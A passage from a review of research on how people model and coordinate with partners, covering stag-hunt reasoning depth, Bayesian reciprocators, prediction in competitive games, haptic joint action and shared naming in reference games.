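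The model fits well on average, but it doesn't describe everyone. On the stricter of two measures, it was the best model for only 24 of the 118 people in the first experiment, fewer than the simple learning model (30) or pure chance (26). The main rival model was also at a disadvantage because it ignores the colour of the die and whose turn it is. The results therefore show that people use such features to coordinate, but not that they imagine a negotiation. The formula itself contains no negotiation, and someone who merely noticed when their partner tended to press would behave the same way. Le Pargneux and colleagues plan to compare the model with models of reasoning levels, which would be a harder test.

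### Hunting with a partner of unknown depth

Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, measured levels of reasoning in a stag hunt where the hunters move around and can watch each other. If your partner reasons at level k, your best strategy is to reason at level k + 1. You therefore need to know how deeply your partner is reasoning, which you can infer from what they do.

Six people played, each with a computer partner, in a maze with one stag and two rabbits. The rabbits stayed still, and whoever reached one got 10 points. The stag ran away, and the two hunters could catch it only by closing in from both sides, which earned them 20 points each. Each hunter started with 15 points and lost one with every move. A hunter who caught a rabbit on the fifth move finished the round with 20 points, while two who caught the stag on the eighth finished with 27 each.

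Each person played 40 rounds, in alternating blocks with two kinds of partner. One reasoned at level 1, the lowest in Yoshida and colleagues' numbering, and went for a rabbit unless both hunters were already near the stag. The other reasoned at level 5 and chased the stag even when a rabbit was close by. A level-1 hunter assumes that everyone else wanders at random and is therefore unlikely to help with the stag, so she usually prefers rabbits. A hunter at a higher level expects her partner to come and will start after the stag while the partner is still far away. She will also take a longer route to the far side of the stag, to leave the near side to her partner.

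To estimate how people reasoned, Yoshida and colleagues used inverse planning with β = 1, but with levels of reasoning in place of goals, so that each level got a score for how well it predicted a person's moves. They compared 16 models:

- In eight fixed models, the person plays at one level throughout, from 1 to 8.
- In eight inference models, the person updates a guess about the partner's level after every move and plays one level above it. The models differ in the highest level that the person thinks a partner might have, again from 1 to 8.

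The inference models explained the data better than the fixed ones. The best one had a ceiling of 5, so people could play at up to level 6. In Yoshida and colleagues' example, one person correctly worked out each computer partner's level and played one level above it.

Level 5 is much deeper than economists usually find. Yoshida and colleagues mention estimates of about two or three from games that people play only once, and of one and a half to two from another model. They suggest that repeated play gives people more reason to model an opponent accurately, and note that the levels don't mean quite the same thing in each model. The estimate also pools the moves of only six people, and no computer partner reasoned above level 5, so nobody had any use for a higher ceiling. High levels are also hard to tell apart, because strategies from level 4 upwards were nearly identical in the simpler version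 of the hunt that Yoshida and colleagues simulated. Simply learning that a partner goes for stags would also have been enough to beat the fixed models, which can't adapt to the partner at all. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people adjust to the partner they have, but poor evidence that they think five levels deep. The researchers don't claim that people calculate any of this consciously.

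They also raise a difficulty for inferring motives from a stag hunt. Two selfish hunters who reason deeply can settle into the same behaviour as two shallow thinkers who, like the helpers with a positive ρ, each value the other's catch. An analyst can distinguish the two pairs only from the rounds before they settle, because a deep thinker changes strategy to suit the partner and an altruist doesn't.

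### Caring about partners who care back

Someone who values every partner's reward can easily be exploited. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that avoids this by caring only about partners who seem to be like itself. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator, and its utility is

U_i = R_i + Σ R_j × (belief that j has the same utility function)

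Here R_i is the agent's own reward, and the sum runs over everyone else affected. The agent values a partner's reward as much as its own if it is sure that the partner is another reciprocator, and ignores that reward if it is sure that the partner is not.

Suppose Omar, a reciprocator, can give up 1 unit of reward to give Nadia 3, or do nothing. Giving is worth −1 + 3 × b to him, where b is the probability he assigns to her being a reciprocator too, so he gives if b is above one third. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the starting value of b at one half, so reciprocators begin by giving. They divide the other half among the other types in the simulation, here a selfish type that values only its own reward and an altruistic type that values everyone's equally.

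Now suppose Nadia has a chance to give and doesn't. She may be selfish, or she may have refused by mistake. But if Omar refused her a moment ago, she may also be a reciprocator who now doubts him. To tell whether her refusal was justified, he has to consider what she believes about him. The table shows his beliefs about her if everyone does the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time.

| What Nadia does | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
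|---|---|---|---|
| Gives on the first turn | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Keeps on the first turn | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| Keeps after Omar kept | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Gives after Omar kept | 17% | 8% | 75% |

When Omar keeps first, Nadia's belief that he is a reciprocator falls to 17%, which is below one third. A reciprocator in her position would therefore keep too, so when she does, Omar becomes more confident in her. If he ignored her beliefs about him, he would expect a reciprocator to give regardless. Her refusal would then look selfish, and his belief in her would fall to 17%. He would refuse her in return, so one slip could end cooperation between two people who were both willing to cooperate.

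The strategy looks less attractive in the last row. If Nadia gives to Omar after he has refused her, he concludes that she is probably an altruist. He then thinks it too unlikely that she is like him to give up anything for her benefit, although he will still accept what she gives. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a parochial cooperator.

Omar's beliefs about Nadia depend on her beliefs about him, which depend on his about her, so the regress returns. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid it with a form of common knowledge, in which each player assumes that both saw the same events and know that they did. Omar can then work out what Nadia believes about him by asking what an outsider who had seen everything they both saw would believe. The cooks who used Bayesian Delegation relied on a similar simplification when they treated their own moves as evidence about their own jobs.

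The researchers then simulated evolution in populations of reciprocators, selfish players and altruists. Types that earned more became more common over the generations. Each encounter had different costs, benefits and options.

- When players met repeatedly in private, selfish players did best in relationships of one or two encounters, and reciprocators became the most common type from three encounters on. With nine encounters, they remained so as long as fewer than 30% of actions were errors.
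- When players met only once but others could watch, reciprocators became the most common type once enough of the encounters were public.
- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reciprocators beat well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, under nearly all the conditions tested. They could also sustain cooperation at two to three times the error rate at which those strategies broke down.

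The agent does worse when players misperceive what others did, because it assumes that everyone saw the same thing. Two players who saw different things therefore go on reasoning as if they agreed. When all encounters were public, selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong.

These results come from computer simulations. They show that conditional caring, combined with inference about others' motives, can be successful enough to spread, but not that people reason this way or that human cooperation evolved like this. The simulated players also had an advantage over real strangers because they knew every type of player in the population from the start.

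### How well people predict each other

Many direct measurements of how well people predict what someone else will do come from competitive games. In *Humans depart from optimal computational models of interactive decision-making during competition*, Steixner-Kumar, Rusch and colleagues (2022) used the same task to study both competition and cooperation. Two players faced the same pair of doors, one hiding a pot of gold and the other a tiger. In every round, a player could open a door or give up a point to listen for a growl, which correctly indicated the tiger's door 70% of the time. Each player also got a hint about what the other had just done, and the hint was correct 80% of the time. Before acting, each player had to predict the other's action.

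The researchers randomly assigned half of the 124 participants in the main version to cooperate and half to compete. Cooperating players gained most by opening the correct door together, while competing players gained most when they were right and the other player was wrong.

| | Cooperation | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the other player's action | 91% | 81% |
| Times a player listened before a door was opened | 5.2 | 3.2 |
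| Door openings that were correct | 85% | 71% |

Steixner-Kumar and colleagues also compared the players' scores with those of two computer models that plan optimally for a partner who doesn't reason about them. One plans only for the current round, and the other plans one round further ahead. Both models outscored people in competition, but in cooperation people outscored the one-round model and matched the two-round model. The researchers think that competing players treated the task as a race and opened a door too soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because the one-round model listened even less than competing players did and still scored higher.

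The difference in prediction is also smaller than it looks, because most actions in both conditions were "listen". A rough calculation from the averages suggests that always predicting "listen" would have been right about 84% of the time in cooperation and 76% in competition. On that basis, people beat this simple strategy by about seven percentage points in cooperation and five in competition. Cooperating players had partners who were easier to predict because they listened longer before acting, but the figures don't show that cooperating players were much better at working out what their partners were thinking.

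Rock, paper, scissors gives a cleaner measure, because players can win more than a third of the time only by finding a pattern in their opponent's moves. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analysed an earlier experiment in which 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven computer opponents. Each opponent followed a fixed rule 90% of the time.

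| What the opponent's next move depended on | People's win rate |
|---|---|
| One previous move, its own or the player's (four opponents) | 58–67% |
| Its own previous move and whether it had won, lost or tied (two opponents) | 40% and 41% |
| The last result and how it had changed its move before that (one opponent) | 34%, no better than chance |

One of the opponents that people beat only about 40% of the time followed a fairly simple rule, which people had 300 rounds to notice. It repeated its move after a win, switched in one direction after a loss, and switched in the other direction after a tie.

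To find out what makes such rules hard, Cross and colleagues built a model in which a language model, GPT-4o, proposes explanations of the opponent's behaviour and keeps those that predict well. It succeeded and failed against much the same opponents as people, except that it did badly against one that copied the player's last move. When the researchers told the model the opponent's rule, it won over 80% of its games against every opponent except the hardest. Letting it keep more hypotheses or making its guesses more varied didn't help. A hint to watch whether the opponent's switches depended on the last result raised its win rate against the two opponents of middling difficulty to 67% and 72%. The model therefore mainly had trouble finding the right rule, and could mostly use the rule once it had it.

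It is less certain that the same is true of people. The researchers gave the rules and hints only to the model, and its win rates over the course of a game only loosely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.81 between one half of the participants and the other. But the explanation fits what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found in Block Words, where people's wrong guesses seemed to depend on which words came to mind.

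Some of these limits probably matter less when people cooperate. Competitors have good reason to be unpredictable, and those in the tiger task became harder to predict over time, but cooperating partners can make themselves easier to predict. *Communication and action predictability* recounts Schelling's argument from the 1960s that people who can't communicate should choose whatever the other person would expect. For example, two people who have agreed to meet in Vienna but forgotten to say where might both go to Karl's Church because it stands out. A cooperating partner also usually has a recognisable purpose, which rules out most of the arbitrary patterns that the computer opponents followed.

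People could easily have the same trouble thinking of the right explanation when cooperating, though. The computer opponents weren't hiding anything or adapting to the player, so rivalry doesn't explain why people missed their rules. A well-meaning colleague with an unusual routine might be just as hard to understand, and one whose intentions shift would be harder still. Researchers could test this by having people play the same seven opponents and rewarding them for matching the opponent's move instead of beating it. The patterns would be identical, so any improvement would have to come from cooperation.

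## Whether people model a partner's goals or only predict the partner's actions

The computer opponents at rock, paper, scissors had no goals, so the people who beat them must have done so by finding patterns in their moves. People may often treat teammates the same way, learning what a partner tends to do without considering why.

This matters to an analyst who estimates reward functions. Dana's reward function can describe what she cares about regardless of how Luis thinks about her. But Wu and colleagues also assume that Luis weighs possible reward profiles for her. If he only remembers what she usually does, that half of their model doesn't describe how he thinks.

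### Goals, habits or contact

Suppose Ruth and Ben are carrying desks out of an office with two doors. They have moved ten without discussing the route, and Ben, at the front, has headed for the left door seven times. They are about to move the next desk, and Ruth again has to go the same way as Ben.

Ruth may work out that Ben wants to get the desks to the lift, which is nearer the left door. Inverse planning is a theory of how people infer goals from actions in this way, and models of helping, team membership and delegation build on it.

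She may also simply count. In fictitious play, a player assumes that the partner will go on choosing each action as often as before, and makes the best response to that:

P(partner's next action) = times the partner has chosen it / rounds played so far

If picking the same door is worth 1 to Ruth and picking different doors is worth 0, her expected payoff is 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. She needs to know her own payoffs but not Ben's. Brown introduced the procedure in 1951 as a way to solve games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019) explain in *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies* that it suits only partners whose habits stay the same. If two players reach a Nash equilibrium where each would lose by switching alone, they will stay there, but in some games they never settle.

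A third possibility is that Ruth feels the desk swing left and swings with it. This is closest to interaction theory, which the philosopher Shaun Gallagher proposed as an alternative to theories of mindreading. In *The practice of mind*, Gallagher (2001) argued that explaining and predicting mental states is a specialised skill, and that people mainly understand each other through bodily ways of interacting that begin in infancy. He also objected that researchers sometimes use experiments on people who only watch to draw conclusions about people who interact. That objection applies to most of the evidence for inverse planning. A participant who is asked to rate an alien's goal will think about goals, whether or not she would do so while carrying a desk.

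Interaction theory has a mild form and a strong form. Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, illustrate the mild form with an acquaintance who has just suffered an injustice and is flushed and frowning. You might infer that she is angry from what you know about people, or by imagining yourself in her place. Gallagher holds that you can often just see her anger, as you see your own car in the driveway without deducing it from a red shape. Overgaard and Michael reply that several defenders of the older theories accept this, so the disagreement is one of degree. The disagreement also makes little difference to reward functions, because if Ruth can see that Ben wants the lift, she still has an idea of what he wants.

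The strong form is a real alternative to both accounts. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, argue that the process of interacting can complement and even replace what happens in each person's mind. If it does replace it, Ruth may coordinate well with Ben without having any idea of his goals or habits.

As long as nothing changes, all three accounts predict that Ruth will go left. Suppose the lift then breaks down, and the only stairs are beside the right door. Ruth and Ben both know this, and Ruth goes ahead to prop a door open before Ben has picked anything up.

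- If she understands his goal, she props the right door.
- If she only counts, she props the left one. Her count won't favour the right door until Ben has used it five more times.
- If she depends on contact, she has nothing to go on until they are both holding the desk again.

The same problem came up when Premack and Woodruff concluded that a chimpanzee could recognise a human actor's intentions in filmed scenes. As Baggs (2020) recounts in *Book Review*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the animal might only have learned which things go together. Dennett proposed testing whether it understood false beliefs, because the two explanations predict different behaviour in such a test.

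### Two hands joined by a spring

Chackochan and Sanguineti's experiment is similar to the desk example. Thirty students at the University of Genoa worked in 15 pairs, and each held a robotic handle that moved a cursor on their own screen. The partners couldn't see, hear or talk to each other, but the robots simulated a spring between their hands, pulling them together with about 1.5 newtons (roughly the weight of 150 grams) for every centimetre between them.

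Both players had to move from the same start to the same target, 10 cm away, in about two seconds. On the way, each had to pass through a via-point, a small circle that only that player could see. Player 1's lay early on the route and below the straight line to the target, and Player 2's lay late and above it. After each movement, both got a score out of 100 that was higher if they passed close to their own via-point and stayed close to their partner. Both would score best by travelling together along one winding path through both via-points, but nobody had told either player about the other's via-point.

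The pairs made 12 movements without the spring, 120 in the phase with it and 24 more without it. Chackochan and Sanguineti varied how much players knew about their partner, with five pairs in each group:

- The haptic group could only feel the pull of the spring.
- The visuo-haptic group also saw an arrow that showed the size and direction of the force.
- The partner-visible group saw the partner's cursor.

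The researchers compared the movements with calculations of what two kinds of ideal player would do. Both kinds want to pass through their own via-point, keep the force low and save effort. In the Nash prediction, each player's movement is the best response to the other's. Their hands travel together through both via-points with little force between them, and neither leads. In the "no-partner" prediction, each player plans as if the partner's pulls were random noise, steering firmly to their own via-point and letting the spring drag them towards the other one. Player 1 therefore leads early in the movement and follows later.

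The two predicted paths look similar, so the researchers also measured whether each player was leading or following. They multiplied the force on each hand by that hand's velocity during the 0.3 seconds before it passed a via-point. A player who moves against the spring's pull is leading, and one who moves with it is following.

All three groups improved with practice. The partner-visible group learned fastest and ended up closer to the partner's hidden via-point than the haptic group did. At first, players in every group took turns leading within each movement. In the better-informed groups, these roles gradually faded and the two hands moved in step, much as in the Nash prediction. The haptic pairs kept alternating until the end, as in the no-partner prediction. Their roles at the second via-point were significantly more distinct than those of the visuo-haptic group (p = 0.03) and the partner-visible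 group (p = 0.01), but the groups did not differ significantly at the first. The significant differences are tentative because each group had only five pairs, and Chackochan and Sanguineti advise caution about generalising from them.

The researchers then simulated the learning with a simple form of fictitious play based only on the latest movement. Each simulated player estimated the forces its partner had just applied, assumed the partner would repeat them, and planned its best movement in response. When given better information, the simulated players moved more in step and their roles became less distinct, as in the real pairs. Calculating the Nash prediction requires knowing both players' goals, but the simulated players came close to it without knowing that their partner had a via-point. The real players may not have known either, since they gave no consistent answer when asked afterwards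 what their partner had been doing.

This shows that people could learn the task by predicting actions, but not that they do. Chackochan and Sanguineti did not simulate players who infer goals, and they chose some of the model's settings to match the haptic group. The via-points also never moved, so a player who knew the partner's goal would have acted the same way as one who knew only the partner's usual path. The same was true of Ruth and Ben before the lift broke down. The researchers accept that players who could see the partner's cursor may have guessed that the partner had their own via-point.

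In two of every 12 training movements, chosen at random, the robots switched the spring off, which could test the role of contact. A haptic player's path would still bend towards the partner's via-point if the player had planned to pass it, but not if they had only been following the pull. Chackochan and Sanguineti don't report these movements separately. They do report that players soon returned to their solo paths after the spring was switched off permanently, but players who had planned ahead might also have done that as soon as they noticed the change.

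The interviews are weak evidence too, because people can use information that they can't describe. In *Individuals physically interacting in a group rapidly coordinate their movement*, Takagi, Hirashima and colleagues (2019) used virtual elastic bands to connect the hands of 72 people in groups of two, three or four. Everyone in a group tracked the same moving target, but some saw it much less clearly. The weaker trackers improved when they were connected to better ones, and the better trackers did no worse than they did alone. If people had ignored what the forces meant, weak partners should have pulled good ones off the target. The results fitted much better with a model in which each person infers from the force where the others are aiming and combines this with their own view. Yet when the researchers asked about the forces, only some participants guessed that a partner was causing them,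 and none could say how many partners they had.

This is the best evidence from studies that physically connect people's hands that people infer something like a goal while they act. But everyone in a group had the same target, so anyone who worked out where the others were aiming also learned where their own target was. The "goal" was only a position and speed at a given moment, which is much less than a reward function. And the rival model used no information from the partner, so the study doesn't show that inferring the target explains the results better than predicting the partner's movements would.

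### How a simulated player comes to trust a partner

In De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues (2024), in *Computational joint action*, the Genoa group developed fictitious play into a general model of repeated cooperation. Before each round, a player predicts the partner's next action and chooses a response. Afterwards she gets an imperfect view of what the partner did and corrects her prediction:

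next prediction = A × (old prediction + K × (perceived action − old prediction))

A is close to 1 if she believes that the partner's behaviour carries over from round to round. K is the fraction of her error that she corrects. It is higher if she sees the partner clearly, and also if she believes that the partner is erratic, because earlier rounds then predict the next one less well. She chooses her own action with a softmax rule, and her choices become less random with practice.

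De Vicariis and colleagues used a repeated stag hunt to show how trust can develop. Two simulated players move along a line with a rabbit and a stag at fixed places, and after each round each gets a clear or blurred view of where the other went. Going for the rabbit costs 5. Going for the stag costs 1 if the partner is there too and 10 if the partner is at the rabbit. If the player expects to find her partner at the stag, the published settings give

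expected cost of the stag = 1 + 2.25 × variance of the prediction

where the variance measures how far off she thinks her prediction could be. The table gives the values of K and the cost that these settings lead to in the long run, along with what the simulated pairs did.

| What players believe about the partner | View of the partner | K | Expected cost of the stag | What the pairs did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
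| Predictable | Clear | 0.62 | 1.4 | Settled on the stag |
| Predictable | Blurred | 0.09 | 3.1 | Switched between stag and rabbits |
| Erratic | Clear | 0.99 | 24 | Preferred rabbits |
| Erratic | Blurred | 0.62 | 37 | Preferred rabbits |

In the top row, whenever a player sees her partner at the stag, her prediction moves 62% of the remaining way towards it. This lowers her estimate of the stag's cost, so she goes there more often, and her partner sees this and does the same. If a player believes that her partner is erratic, her estimate never falls enough for this to happen. Even if the partner has gone to the stag every time so far, she estimates its cost at 24 and chooses the rabbit, which has a cost of 5.

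De Vicariis and colleagues explain trust by inertia, where trusting players give more weight to the history of the interaction and less to the partner's last action. Inertia can't be the whole explanation, because K is the same, 0.62, for the pairs that settled on the stag and for the most distrustful pairs. In these settings, most of the difference comes from how uncertain the players remain about each other.

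"Trust" here means only that a player expects the partner to do the same thing again. The player has no opinion about the partner's goodwill or goals. De Vicariis and colleagues think players who represented each other's goals and intentions would probably build trust more effectively.

De Vicariis and colleagues also fitted the model to the movements from the 2019 experiment, where it accounted for 86% of the variation. From the movements alone, it correctly identified the haptic group as having the least reliable information about the partner. But they didn't compare it with a model that infers the partner's goals. The model also leaves out any adjustments players make to each other during a movement, which interaction theorists consider most important. De Vicariis and colleagues suggest that these adjustments may explain why roles were more distinct at the second via-point than at the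 first, which the model doesn't fully account for.

A new experiment with 36 people made the task harder by placing one via-point directly above the middle of the route and the other directly below it. Visiting them in either order was equally good, so each pair had to settle on one. Only 7 of 18 players in the haptic group and 9 of 18 in the visuo-haptic group learned to include their partner's via-point, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

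Some pairs got stuck in a cycle, as fictitious play with a short memory would produce. If both players go to their own via-point first, they pull in opposite directions. Each then expects the other to repeat this and goes to the partner's via-point first next time, so they pull in opposite directions again. Knowing the partner's goal would not necessarily have helped, because the players would still have had to work out whose via-point to visit first.

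According to the fitted model, the players who learned relied more on the partner's latest movement and less on earlier ones, and expected the partner to be less predictable. In the simulated stag hunt, however, players cooperated only once they believed the partner was predictable. The tasks may call for different attitudes, since stag hunters have to persist with one choice and players in this task had to be ready to change the order. The estimates for players who did not learn are rough, because people who make nearly the same movement every time reveal little about how they would respond to a change.

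### Remembering what a partner was looking for

In *What's Yours Is Mine*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what people remember for signs that they represent a partner's goals. They started from the idea that partners treat a task as something "we" are doing, and so keep each other's goals in mind in case they have to swap roles.

In each of three experiments, 15 pairs of strangers sat side by side in front of a screen that showed 8, 16 or 32 small pictures. Partners searched for different categories, such as animals and plants, and each pressed a key to indicate whether their own target was present. A trial succeeded only if both answered correctly. After 360 trials, they took an unexpected memory test in separate rooms. They saw 120 pictures, half of them new, from their own category, their partner's category and the distractors, and said which ones had appeared in the search. Each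 old picture had appeared in three trials.

The table shows how often people recognised the old pictures.

| Session | Own targets | Partner's targets | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, animals and plants | 79.2% | 53.5% | 29.0% |
| Experiment 2, man-made objects | 69.7% | 76.0% | 43.8% |
| Experiment 3, same day | 83.7% | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| Experiment 3, three days later | 87.7% | 62.5% | 45.3% |

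People also claimed to recognise between 22% and 32% of the new pictures. After subtracting these false alarms, people recognised more of the partner's targets than of the distractors, by 20, 36, 17 and 10 percentage points in the four sessions. The effect is clear on the first day in all three experiments but much weaker after three days (p = 0.037). By then the participants had already taken one memory test, so they may have been expecting another.

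Li and colleagues also expected people to take longer to answer "absent" when the partner's target was on the screen. The delay was significant in Experiment 2 and the second session of Experiment 3, but not in Experiment 1 or the first session of Experiment 3. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes it as a result of all three experiments. In the second session of Experiment 3, the partners swapped categories and searched faster than before, but they had also had a lot of practice and had just seen many of the pictures in the memory test. The experiment had no comparison group that kept its old categories or got new ones, so we can't tell how much remembering the partner's targets contributed.

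The main gap in the design is that nobody did the search alone. People might remember plants better than chairs because the instructions mentioned plants, whether or not anyone was looking for them. *When two actors perform different tasks* (Yamaguchi, Shah and Hommel, 2021) shows why a solo condition matters. People respond more slowly just after a change of task, and earlier studies had found this slowdown even when a partner had done the other task, which researchers took as a sign that people represent a partner's task as their own. Yamaguchi and colleagues found the slowdown again, but it was even larger when people worked alone and nobody did the other task.

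An earlier memory experiment did include people working alone. *Are co-attention effects on memory limited to group members?* (Azaad, Scheele and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2013, Eskenazi and colleagues asked people to respond to words from one of three categories. Those who worked beside a partner later recalled more words from the partner's category, but not from the category that neither had to respond to. This makes it more likely that the partner contributed to Li and colleagues' result too. The effect seems to depend on having the partner nearby. In *The Joint Action Effect on Memory as a Social Phenomenon*, it was weaker when a partition separated the partners and no longer significant when they sat in different rooms.

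Neither rival account predicts the better memory for the partner's targets. Li's participants could have predicted their partner's actions by counting how often the partner pressed "present", without remembering any of the plants. They couldn't have relied on contact during the test, because each took it alone. The memory advantage depended on distance, which fits interaction theory better, since a goal that someone has merely noted should be just as easy to remember with the partner next door. The results suggest that people keep track of a partner's goal once they know it, but they don't show that people work it out from what the partner does, because the experimenters had assigned the goals.

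### A test that would separate the accounts

Much of the evidence from experiments with connected hands fits all three accounts. Better information should help people whether they infer goals, predict movements or respond to a pull, so the faster learning and fading roles in the better-informed groups don't favour any one account. The cycling pairs are evidence for short-memory prediction, at least in that task, while the memory results favour the view that people infer goals.

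The observer experiments remain the strongest evidence that people infer unfamiliar goals from behaviour, but Gallagher's objection still applies to them. To answer it, researchers would have to change the situation while people are acting together. Chackochan and Sanguineti suggest testing whether players can transfer what they have learned to other tasks, and their own apparatus would make this fairly easy. After the 120 movements, the researchers could move the starting point to the top of the screen and switch the spring off for the next attempt. A player who knew where the partner had been trying to go would bend her path towards that place from the new direction. A player who knew only the partner's usual path would expect the old curve. A player who had relied on the spring's pull would head only for her own via-point.

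An analyst with recordings of a team can make a similar comparison without a new experiment. She can fit one model in which each member considers which reward profiles the others might have, and another in which each member only counts the others' actions. The moments just after the situation changes would be the most informative, because the two models then predict different actions.

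## What people learn about a partner over time and carry over to a new one

Elena has just started work as a heart surgeon, and Marcus is a physician who looks after the same patients before and after she operates. In their first weeks, she can't tell whether he wants to help her or outshine her, and his aim may vary from day to day. A few months later, they have their own names for things, which nobody else on the ward would understand, and after a year their patients may be doing better. If Elena then moves to another hospital, she will have to find out how much of what she learned with Marcus still works with somebody else.

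### A partner who keeps changing sides

Philippe, Janet and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms involved in adaptation to fluctuating intentions of others*, studied people playing a game in which the other player kept switching between cooperation and competition. Thirty-one people played 163 rounds of a card game in a brain scanner. In each round, the player chose a red or a black king and won 10 cents if the other player chose the same colour. The experimenters didn't tell them whether the other player was a partner or an opponent.

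The other player was in fact an algorithm that predicted each person's choice from their last two choices and results. After five random rounds, it alternated between 13 competitive rounds, in which it tried to pick the other colour, and 10 cooperative rounds, in which it tried to match. People got no signal when it switched. A person does best by sticking to one colour when the algorithm cooperates, because that makes them easy to match, and by choosing at random when it competes.

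People won 60% of the cooperative rounds and 44% of the competitive ones. Random choices would have won half of each, so people gained a little from cooperation, and the algorithm exploited them when it competed. Someone who stuck to one colour would have gained much more from cooperation. People's results didn't improve over the session, so they apparently never learned the schedule.

People took it as a clue when the other player acted as a cooperative partner would, keeping a card after the two had matched or switching after they hadn't. For each of the last two rounds in which this happened, people were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep their own colour. Winning the last round had a larger effect, about 16 points.

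Philippe and colleagues compared several kinds of learner that might explain these choices:

- Win-stay, lose-switch repeats a winning choice and changes a losing one.
- Reinforcement learning gradually raises the value of a colour that wins and lowers the value of one that loses.
- A sequence learner looks for patterns in the other player's recent choices.
- An influence model adds to reinforcement learning an estimate of how one's own choice will affect the other player's next one.
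- A recursive model predicts the other player by working out what that player expects.

The influence and recursive models each came in cooperative, competitive and mixed versions. The mixed influence model explained the choices best, with a 98% probability of being the best fit for more players than any other model. It combines two "experts". The cooperative expert assumes that choosing red now will draw the other player towards red, and the competitive expert assumes that it will drive them away. A controller gives more weight to whichever expert more strongly favours one colour.

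Suppose the cooperative expert favours red by 0.8 and the competitive expert favours black by 0.3. If the controller turns the difference of 0.5 into a weight with a standard logistic curve, the cooperative expert gets 62% of the weight, and the player favours red by 0.62 × 0.8 − 0.38 × 0.3, or 0.38. The model also gives each person a bias towards trust or suspicion. If a suspicious player subtracts 1.5 from the difference, the cooperative expert's weight falls to 27% and the player has almost no preference between the colours.

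Philippe and colleagues use "reliability" to mean the strength of an expert's preference, not how often the expert has been right. They found that people were more likely to keep their colour after an unexpected loss if the model classed the other player as cooperative at that moment. This makes sense, because a player who switches after every loss is hard to match. But the difference disappeared when the researchers sorted the rounds by what the algorithm was actually doing (p = 0.84). People may have been acting on mistaken beliefs about the other player, but the model was fitted to the same choices, so its classifications can't confirm what people believed.

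In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, both involved in valuing rewards, rose as the model gave more weight to the cooperative expert relative to the competitive one. The researchers suggest that the ventral striatum activity may partly reflect the expectation of winning more often. Unexpected results produced a stronger signal in the right temporoparietal junction, a region associated with theory of mind, when the model classed the other player as competitive. No region was specific to one expert.

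The model needs only two hypotheses about a partner's attitude, both present from the start. A player can therefore treat a partner's sudden change as a switch from one familiar attitude to the other. In the simulated stag hunt of De Vicariis and colleagues, by contrast, players who thought their partner was erratic stopped trusting them. An analyst who estimates rewards from recordings also has to allow for switches in attitude.

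### Names that only two people understand

Elena may eventually decide that Marcus is on her side. They can then start to build common ground, the information that two people believe they share. Psychologists usually study this with reference games, in which one person repeatedly has to get another to pick the right object from a set.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave eight pairs of students 12 tangrams, abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. A screen separated the partners. The director had the figures in a set order, and the matcher had to put a second set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. They did the task six times, with a new order each time, and all six rounds took about 25 minutes.

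One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. The share of figures that needed only a description from the director and an "okay" from the matcher rose from 18% in the first round to 84% in the last.

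Within each round, directors used fewer words as they went, since they need less information to pick out a figure when fewer are left on the table. In the first round, they used 4.6 fewer words with each position they filled, but in the last round only 0.4 fewer. By then they were relying on short names the pair had already accepted, so the other figures on the table hardly mattered.

### Starting again with someone else

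In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (1992), Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the matcher after six rounds and varied what the second matcher had done during those rounds. Each condition had eight groups of three students. The last column shows how often directors introduced a figure as already familiar, as in "the ice skater" rather than "someone skating".

| What the second matcher had done | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher | Introduced as familiar to second matcher |
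|---|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the director, seeing and hearing everything | 8.8 | 15.4 | 86% |
| Saw and heard everything on video in another room | 11.3 | 22.6 | 50% |
| Heard the conversation but couldn't see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 18% |
| Did an unrelated task elsewhere | 8.2 | 30.4 | 10% |

Directors who met a complete newcomer already had a short name for every figure, but they rarely began with it. In the first round with the newcomer, they still used fewer words than the 40.7 per figure that their first matchers had needed, and Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark think this was because practice had made the figures easier to describe. In later rounds, directors used about as many words with the newcomer as they had with their first partner.

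Directors knew that the matchers on video had the same information as those who had sat beside the director, but still treated the video matchers as sharing less of it. Directors can't have chosen their words only in response to how well the matcher was doing, because every director whose matcher had sat beside them introduced the very first figure as familiar. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran the conditions as separate experiments and the video groups came from a different university.

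### From one partner to people in general

If Elena started from nothing with every colleague, she would never learn what surgeons and physicians usually mean. If she assumed that everyone talked like Marcus, she would confuse most of them. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, propose that people avoid both mistakes by keeping beliefs at two levels, one about each partner and one about the community:

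P(partner's meanings, community's meanings | conversation) ∝ P(conversation | partner's meanings) × P(partner's meanings | community's meanings) × P(community's meanings)

A partner's words and actions are direct evidence about that partner's meanings. They are also indirect evidence about the partner's community, because partners tend to resemble the community they come from.

Suppose Elena wonders whether other people would understand "the skater" as a description of a certain figure. She thinks it equally likely that 90% of people would understand it and that only 30% would. One round with a person is enough for her to learn whether that person understands it. The table shows how confident she is that the next stranger will understand.

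| Partners who have understood so far | Two-level beliefs | Every partner separate | One language for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 100% |
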